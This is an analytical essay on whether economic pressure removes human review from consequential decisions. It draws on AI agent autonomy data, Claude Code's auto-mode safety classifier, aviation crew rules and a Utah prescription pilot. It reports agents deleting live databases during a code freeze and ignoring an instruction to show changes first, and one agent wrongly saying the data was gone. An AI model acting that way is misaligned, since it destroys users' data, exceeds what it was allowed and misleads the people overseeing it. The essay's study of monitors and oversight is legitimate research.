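# Does cost pressure to remove human review extend to high-stakes, irreversible decisions?

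## The argument that costly errors keep people in charge

Automated systems now approve payments, screen insurance claims, steer vehicles and write software. In many of these settings a person still reviews what the system proposes before it takes effect, which costs the organisation money in wages, training and delays. As artificial intelligence (AI) gets cheaper, the reviewer's wage makes up a growing share of the cost of each decision, so the organisation has more reason to remove the reviewer. People who study AI disagree about whether this pressure will stop at decisions where a mistake does little harm or extend to those where a mistake could kill people, ruin them, or destroy something nobody can restore.

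Review means that a person examines a machine's proposed decision, with the time and authority to change it, before it takes effect. Delegation means letting the decision take effect without review. A nominal sign-off, in which a person formally approves a decision without the time or information to examine it, works like delegation. The error cost of a decision is the loss it causes if it is wrong, whoever bears that loss. An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only by incurring a loss close to the original one. Irreversibility and high stakes often occur together, but a decision can have one without the other. Nobody can unsend an email, but most mistaken emails do almost no harm. A mistaken transfer of a million dollars may also do little harm if the receiving bank returns the money the next day.

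### The stakes argument

One hopeful view, the stakes argument, is that firms will let machines act alone where mistakes are cheap but keep human review where mistakes are expensive. Nobody would have to force them to, because paying a reviewer would cost less than the mistakes. A prominent version appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose tool comparable to electricity or the internet, in contrast to the view of AI as a superintelligence that people would struggle to contain.

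In discussing the future of work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They expect an "ever-present temptation" to remove people and let a system do a large task end to end, because people slow things down. But removing them also makes the system's behavior harder to understand and correct, which raises the risk of accidents. They expect that risk to act as a "natural check" on how much control firms give up, mainly because poorly controlled AI, in their view, makes too many errors to be good business.

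They also argue that a system will have to perform reliably on less critical decisions long before an organisation gives it authority over consequential ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it rather than trust it with more consequential tasks. They regard this sequence as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not a matter of luck.

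Their evidence is mostly about slow adoption. In earlier work, they and their co-authors compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, in areas like criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables. They attribute much of the lag to safety, and point to a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software supplier Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is good evidence that organisations hesitate to use complex models when lives or liberty are at stake, but weaker evidence that they keep human review, since the result of an old, simple formula can also take effect without anyone examining it.

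Narayanan and Kapoor put several limits on their claim. They say market forces will give firms an adequate incentive "in many cases", and regulation should fill the gaps. Races to the bottom on safety have been common, they note, in industries including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment making, because companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety. They argue that the market rewarded caution in self-driving cars but not in social media, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They concede that a very large deployer might do catastrophic damage before its bad habits put it out of business. They also exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

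The human control they expect to survive includes more than review. They think that having a person approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, live monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, fail-safes, limits on what a system can access, and designs that keep actions reversible. A firm that stops reviewing individual decisions therefore doesn't disprove their view. They expect people to stay in control of high-stakes decisions, but the stronger argument that large error costs keep people reviewing consequential decisions goes beyond what they claim for routine work.

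In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so technical improvement alone cannot remove them. They also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, which makes it harder to test. If a firm hands a dangerous decision to a machine, the prediction may have been wrong, or the firm may have ignored the advice.

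### The review threshold

A little arithmetic makes the argument more exact. Suppose a machine decides wrongly with probability *e*, a wrong decision costs *L*, and a reviewer costs *c* per decision and catches a share *d* of the errors. Without review, the expected loss on each decision is *e* × *L*. With review it is *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*: the reviewer's cost plus the errors that slip through. Review is the cheaper course when

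*c* < *e* × *d* × *L*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*e* × *d*).

The right-hand side of the second form is the review threshold, the loss from an error above which a review costs less than the errors it prevents. If a review costs $10, the machine errs 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, the threshold is 10 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $1,250. A firm that bears its own losses should review a decision if an error would cost it $50,000, and leave the decision to the machine if an error would cost it $500.

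If the machine improves until it errs once in 10,000 decisions, the threshold rises to $125,000, and the same $50,000 decision now falls below it. What counts as "high stakes" in the stakes argument therefore depends on the machine's error rate. Even a firm that pays for every mistake will delegate larger decisions as machines get better, and by this reckoning it will be right to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the limits on AI lie outside the systems, because the error rate is a property of the system and a change in it is enough to move the threshold.

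The firm does have to know the error rate, though, and low rates are expensive to establish. If a run of checked decisions contains no errors, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about three divided by the number of decisions. Showing that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 checked decisions without a mistake, or $300,000 of review at $10 each. A lender can collect such a record in weeks, but an organisation that makes two grave decisions a year never will, so it has to assume that a record from easier decisions carries over to hard ones. The claim that systems are proven on less critical work first depends on that assumption. Epic's sepsis tool had a good record in one setting that did not carry over to the next.

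The catch rate matters as much as the error rate, and 80% may be too high. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. As an illustration, the paper applies the model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. Over 38 cases, the clinician working alone matched the expert panel on every finding 44.7% of the time, the AI system 36.8%, and the clinician with the system's help 39.5%, while spending about a third less time per case. Under the model, those figures imply that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the system's errors. The paper does not claim to have validated the model, and one clinician is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Still, a catch rate that low has a large effect on the threshold.

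| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review threshold at $10 per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | $1,250 |
| 1% | 9.3% | about $10,750 |
| 0.01% | 80% | $125,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.3% | about $1.08 million |

A weak reviewer raises the threshold for human review just as a better machine does, and the two can reinforce each other. Workers in the model weigh their own gains and losses, which are usually smaller than the institution's, so a worker may rationally stop checking an output that the employer would want checked. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in skill or machine quality can cause an abrupt switch between the two. (The switch becomes gradual if the model includes a cost that rises with heavier delegation.) Huang and colleagues also find that a more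 capable system can leave the institution worse off, because people who are poor at checking are tempted to give up manual work they did well. A firm can therefore be right to pay for review and still get only a nominal sign-off.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a study of overreliance, the habit of accepting wrong AI output, in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. This supports the stakes argument's assumption that people take more care when errors are serious, provided the reviewer can see the consequences.

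The simple threshold also treats each decision as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a similar rule, comparing the cost of reviewing one action with the expected harm from leaving it alone, and then lets errors spread through later unreviewed actions. Let *h* be the expected harm per unreviewed action, *r* the cost of a review and *β* the strength of the spread. If *β* is zero, the best policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *r* and nothing otherwise. If errors spread, some review can be worthwhile even when *h* is below *r*, and the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*) / (2*βh*), where that is less than one. In the book's example, harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy still reviews about a fifth of the actions. Treating decisions as separate also causes the simple rule's difficulty with many small decisions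 that add up to a large outcome.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision deserves more caution than its average outcome suggests. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about developing natural land, and Claude Henry, independently, wrote about investment under uncertainty. Suppose clearing a site has even odds of earning $100, if the site is ordinary, or losing $80, if it holds something valuable. Clearing it today has an expected value of $10, so a planner who looks only at averages goes ahead. But if a survey next month will show which kind of site it is, a planner who waits will clear the site only if it is ordinary. The expected value of waiting is $35, which is half of $100, minus the $15 cost of the delay.

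The result depends on irreversibility. If the site could be restored for $5, clearing it today and restoring it if necessary would be worth $47.50, and waiting would be a mistake. An irreversible action removes the chance to use what one learns later, and that chance has value even to a planner who is indifferent to risk. Henry showed that someone who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

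The same reasoning applies to review, since it is a short delay during which someone may learn something. Part of the effect is already included in *L*. Take a wrong payment of $5,000, with the same 1% error rate and 80% catch rate as before. If the money can't be recovered, review saves $40 in expected losses and costs $10. If the firm later finds nine in ten of its wrong payments and recovers each for $100, an error that gets through costs $590 on average. Review then saves only $4.72, and the firm does better to pay first and correct errors afterwards. The rest of the effect comes from uncertainty about how often the system errs. While a firm is still learning the error rate, it has reason to keep reviewing irreversible decisions somewhat below the calculated threshold, because it will have a better estimate next year.

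Waiting is valuable only if someone learns something in the meantime. A person who signs off without information just adds delay. The benefit of the information must also outweigh the harm of waiting for it, which may not be the case when harm arrives within seconds.

### The opposing model

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu start from similar arithmetic in their 2026 paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), but they expect a much worse outcome. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* the time until the outcome is known, and *S* the stock of human experience. A compiler exposes a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad venture investment may take years to show, and the person who approved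 it remains responsible throughout. More computing power changes neither *t* nor *S*, so the two costs diverge. Verification here includes checking after the fact, so it is broader than review.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the wage, and verifies the result when checking costs less than its verification budget. These two conditions give four kinds of task. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify make up the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are expensive to automate stay with people, whether or not they are affordable to verify. In the "Runaway Risk Zone", automation is cheap but verification costs more than the firm will pay. Nothing in the model stops the firm from deploying there. It takes the saving and bets that its share of any loss will be smaller than the cost of checking.

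The argument therefore depends on the size of the verification budget. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the firm chooses the budget that minimises the sum of its verification spending and its expected liability from unverified output. That liability grows with the price the firm pays per failure and with the volume of machine work, and it shrinks as the machines become better aligned with what people want. If the price of failure is close to zero, so is the budget. The budget also falls as machines improve, which is equivalent to the rising review threshold.

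They say firms will still hire experts where liability is high or regulators set a high bar, and they name healthcare, financial services and defence. Elsewhere they expect harm to go unchecked, however serious it is for the people affected. The decision to review depends on the part of the error cost that falls on whoever makes it. Externalised costs, which fall on others, don't affect the decision, and neither does any loss above a legal cap.

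In the model, two further mechanisms weaken verification over time. First, experience comes from practice, so automating junior work reduces the future supply of people able to check machines. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations. That finding measures jobs, and the paper gives no data for its claim that the skill of checking has declined. Second, using AI to check AI lowers the measured cost of verification, but a checker that resembles the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors.

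This argument is theoretical, and its weakest premise is that checking stays expensive. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI tools for regulated firms, finds that reviewers have to check 100% of a plain tool's output because they have no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to give citations and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit on fresh data in 17 of 20 configurations. Such savings also lower the review threshold. If the half that still goes to a person contains nearly all the errors, the error rate in that half almost doubles and the threshold there almost halves. A version of the tool that checked its own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only one to break the error limit, which is consistent with the warning about machines checking machines.

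Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, come closer to describing systems that people come to trust gradually. Their method uses experts' judgments on a sample of outputs to decide which later outputs a firm can release without review. On a set of financial questions, the share released rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert evaluations accumulated, with about 1.20% of released answers wrong. More than three quarters of the answers still went to a person. The method's guarantee covers how often released answers are wrong but doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. If a review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, a 1.2% error rate justifies release without review only where a mistake costs less than about $1,040.

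### What would favour each side

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Both sides expect firms to face constant pressure to automate fully, blame externalised costs for the worst outcomes, and want regulation or liability to correct them. Both also expect people to keep reviewing decisions where the law makes a deployer pay for its errors, so such cases give little reason to prefer either account.

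The stakes argument gains support if firms keep competent reviewers on irreversible decisions that no rule requires them to review, even as AI becomes much cheaper. It also gains support if firms delegate smaller decisions first and move to larger ones only after measured errors fall, or if they bring reviewers back after an expensive mistake without waiting for a court or regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation.

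Evidence that firms assign human review according to their liability, regardless of harm, would support the model of Catalini and colleagues. The clearest example would be two decisions that do similar damage, where a careful reviewer checks the one that exposes the firm to lawsuits and no one checks the other. The model would also fit a pattern in which firms remove review first where mistakes take years to surface, or keep reviewers but give them less and less time for each case.

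The absence of a reviewer is not enough to decide between them. The stakes argument itself recommends delegating a costly decision if the machine's error rate has fallen far enough, so a fair test needs some estimate of the error rate, how often reviewers catch errors, the loss when an error gets through, and who bears that loss. Evidence from military targeting bears on whether high stakes protect review in general, but it doesn't test the claims of an essay that set military AI aside.

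## Software agents: what they are allowed to do without approval

In software development, AI agents already do a great deal of work on their own, and one company has measured how often a human reviewer catches a dangerous action before it runs. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work step by step towards a goal a person has set. Each use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, is a tool call. A user can approve each call before it runs, which is review only if the user examines it, or can let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

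### Who watches the agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a large-scale picture of this work, drawn from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers could follow sessions from start to finish, but they saw only one product. The public API, through which thousands of other organisations build Anthropic's Claude models into their software, gave them a much wider view, but they could study only single tool calls there because Anthropic has no reliable way to link one customer request to the next.

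The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude read each one in context. Claude scored each action's risk from 1 (no consequences if it goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). It also scored the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and estimated whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

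These figures fit the stakes argument but support it only weakly. Agents mostly seem to do low-risk, reversible work with someone nearby, but the data cover one company's customers over a few months, and Claude both did the work and rated it. When Anthropic's staff checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved in a call, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because customers may have people check an agent's output at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real actions.

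The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 125 calls during a job would make one irreversible call on average. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long coding jobs full of repeated file edits, so the share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible may be much higher than 0.8%. However, Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails do little harm. The study reports the share of calls with a person involved separately from the share that are irreversible, so readers can't tell how often a person approved the irreversible calls, which are the ones the stakes argument is about.

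One result does not fit the argument well. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Complex tasks are not necessarily high-stakes, but they are harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

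The data from Claude Code support the second explanation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor would count monitoring as human control, but monitoring comes too late to stop a command that deletes something in a few seconds.

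### A classifier takes over the approvals

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files. Users who tired of the prompts could turn off every check or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a research preview for Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments.

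Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

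According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It does the same for edits inside the project folder, because the user can check and reverse them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Everything else, including system commands and anything that reaches outside the project, goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a fast yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the slower second stage reasons through whatever the first flagged.

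The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway the result. Its default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside the organisation and deploying code to live systems. It also checks what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the action is destructive. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

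Fixed rules let harmless actions through, and the classifier decides on those that could destroy or leak data. If it allows one, the action takes effect without human review. Anthropic has therefore delegated irreversible decisions as well as routine work, whereas the stakes argument predicts that people would handle the dangerous actions and leave the harmless ones to machines. A user may be told when the classifier blocks an action, but gets no warning when it wrongly allows a dangerous one.

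### Why delegation may still be safer

Anthropic argues in its defence that the prompts had mostly been approved without real review. Users approved 97% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command was harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence, although people reject plans when they want something different as well as when they see a danger.

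To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

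| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the test conditions favoured the classifier. The testers had none of their own data at risk, which may have made them less attentive, given the overreliance findings in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. A developer responsible for a company's live database might read the prompt more carefully. The planted commands were also obvious, whereas agents' real mistakes often look like reasonable attempts to solve a problem that go slightly too far.

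Anthropic's engineers tested the classifier on 52 real actions of that kind, including some that employees had refused to approve. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged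 sessions, so differences between the people or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic also paid for the research and has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Outside testers have examined parts of the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

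Even if its results are heavily discounted, a classifier that stops most dangerous commands is safer than a tired user who stops one in seven. The experiment also suggests that a user would add little as a second check, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. With the classifier in place, a user who answers every prompt would prevent six errors, compared with 143 without it, and would spend the same time. The cost of a mistake at which review becomes worthwhile would therefore rise by a factor of about 24, for example from $1,000 to about $24,000.

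A company's only live database can be very valuable, and Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. These are the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The default setting doesn't enforce this advice, so users have to recognise in advance that a session is dangerous and then change the mode. Anthropic chose the default, but apart from damage to its reputation, it bears little of the loss when a customer's data disappears, so it has less reason to be careful than the customer does.

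Besides delegation, another possible response to inattentive users is to change how agents are designed and overseen. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of agents wears down the people who oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of steps, and long use of automation erodes the skill and attention they need to do so. The paper recommends that developers add friction at a few well-chosen points, and that employers rotate overseers and train them to notice fatigue. It is a position paper that draws mainly on earlier research into automation. The 39% of plans that users reject gives it some support, because it suggests that people do push back when they are judging something complete that they can understand.

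Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also want human attention concentrated just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Forty clearly described how agents gain access to tools, but only six clearly described where a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only two how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources for their detail rather than as a representative sample, and developers may have controls they don't publish. Still, an outsider can seldom find out where the checkpoint is in such a system.

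### Two deleted databases

The harm from an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. This request for review was only an instruction, which the agent was able to disregard.

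The agent then produced a message that the data was gone for good, and Lemkin nearly relied on it. But he tried a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the episode unacceptable and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve rollback. These changes limit what the agent can reach and make recovery easier, but they don't require a person to approve deletions.

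In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run reservations and payments, had a similar incident. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Auto mode was not involved, since Cursor is another company's product. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* attributed the failure to the agent's access to live infrastructure, which PocketOS could have avoided by keeping the agent in a test environment.

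Railway at first appeared unable to recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that within days the company had restored everything, apparently in full, and had widened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. PocketOS still lost more than 30 hours of normal operation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, and some of its customers could barely do business during that time. The error therefore also harmed rental firms that had no say in what the agent could do.

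The delayed deletion applies the value of waiting by giving the owner two days to notice a mistake. It costs little and needs no reviewer. Because it reduces the loss from an error, it also reduces the benefit of reviewing each command. Both companies responded to an expensive mistake by making such mistakes easier to undo. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for reversible designs better than it fits the claim that firms will pay people to examine dangerous actions.

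Whether an agent's deletions can be reversed depends on the backup. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim from September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds with a cleanup script it had written itself. The script also destroyed the project's version history, and the developer admitted to not having used a proper backup service. The claim rests on a single Reddit post that its author later deleted, so it is much weaker evidence than the other two cases. Accidents that reach the news also can't establish how often agents destroy data, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

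### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may instead have added human review. In March 2026 its website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell then told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any change made with AI assistance. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site.

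If these reports are right, Amazon restored human review after a costly failure, without waiting for a court or regulator. That would be good evidence for the stakes argument, especially since the company was under pressure to save on labour. It had laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January.

Amazon denies much of the story. It said in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI wrote none of the code responsible, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false. In the incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It had earlier rejected a Financial Times account of a December 2025 disruption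 to one of its cloud services, blaming a misconfigured access role instead, GeekWire reported.

An NDTV report citing Business Insider may reconcile the two versions. It described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If that rule applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, it could be consistent with Amazon's denial. It would also fit the stakes argument better than a rule about AI, because it ties review to how much damage a failure could do.

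Even so, 90 days is a short commitment, and the reports don't show whether the second reviewer had time to examine each change. Amazon also loses sales whenever its checkout stops working, so Catalini and colleagues would expect it to pay for checking too.

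## Airline co-pilots and prescription renewals: review kept, or removed in stages

Amazon sets its own rules on who must check a change to its software, but the law requires two pilots in an airliner and a licensed person to authorize a prescription. A company that wants to remove one of these people must first persuade a government. Aircraft manufacturers have tried this in Europe, so far without success. In Utah, a start-up has won approval for a plan that removes the doctor in stages.

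### Flying the cruise alone

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner and on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, apart from certain turboprops. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise phase alone while the other sleeps, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. Flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing might follow. A second pilot's job is similar to a reviewer's, because they look for errors by the autopilot or the other pilot and have the authority to correct them. It isn't review in the strict sense, because many of the decisions they check are a colleague's and take effect at once.

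Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest in turn, and the aim was to fly these routes with fewer. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through an airline's costs one by one and found that most would stay the same. They expected a benefit only if regulators also let crews stay on duty longer, and they saw no sign of such a change. The industry would also have to pay for new cockpit systems, procedures and training.

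Their report was part of a project that EASA commissioned from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the researchers examined what would change if the resting pilot left the cockpit and the other flew alone for about two and a half hours.

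A pilot flying alone may fall ill or fall asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and cabin crew who checked every 15 minutes might come too late. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly dozed off.

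The sleeping pilot can't always take over at once, either. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and most participants in one experiment struggled to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeper would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

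Nobody checks the solo pilot's decisions, either. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-check, and concluded that the manufacturers' proposal could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

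EASA accepted that conclusion. It now plans to develop new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to make those flights safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI in the same order. AIN reported EASA's change of plan in June 2025 (*EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Five months earlier, the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). Work on cockpit automation continues, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

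### Why the second pilot stayed

The cost of a crash to the industry can't fully explain this outcome. That cost is ruinous, which may be why the concept was presented as equally safe rather than as cheaper and riskier. But the manufacturers themselves asked to fly with one pilot at the controls, and they hadn't given the researchers details of the systems that would compensate for the missing pilot. Because the law forbids the practice, there is also no evidence of what airlines would do if they could choose.

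The burden of proof seems to have mattered more. EASA needed proof of safety to agree, and nobody could supply it. The study did not establish that flying the cruise alone is dangerous. Pilots in the fatigue experiment rated their solo workload as comfortable. Crews who faced an engine fire just after an interrupted solo period handled it as well as other crews did, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. If EASA had instead needed proof of danger to refuse, these results might not have been enough.

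Pilots' unions also opposed the change, and AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) linked the pause to their opposition. Unions have an interest in jobs as well as safety, and their influence on EASA's priorities is hard to rule out, but the consortium's technical reasons do not depend on that influence. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, has relied on those reasons too, quoting the finding in a paper to the United Nations' aviation body.

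A later survey supports the concern about fatigue. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reported that 76.8% of 7,200 respondents had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even if the true share is much lower, a microsleep is more dangerous when nobody else is in the cockpit. Fatigue also sometimes makes the second pilot a poor check.

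### Utah's plan to remove the doctor

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency can jointly suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the office announced a pilot with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

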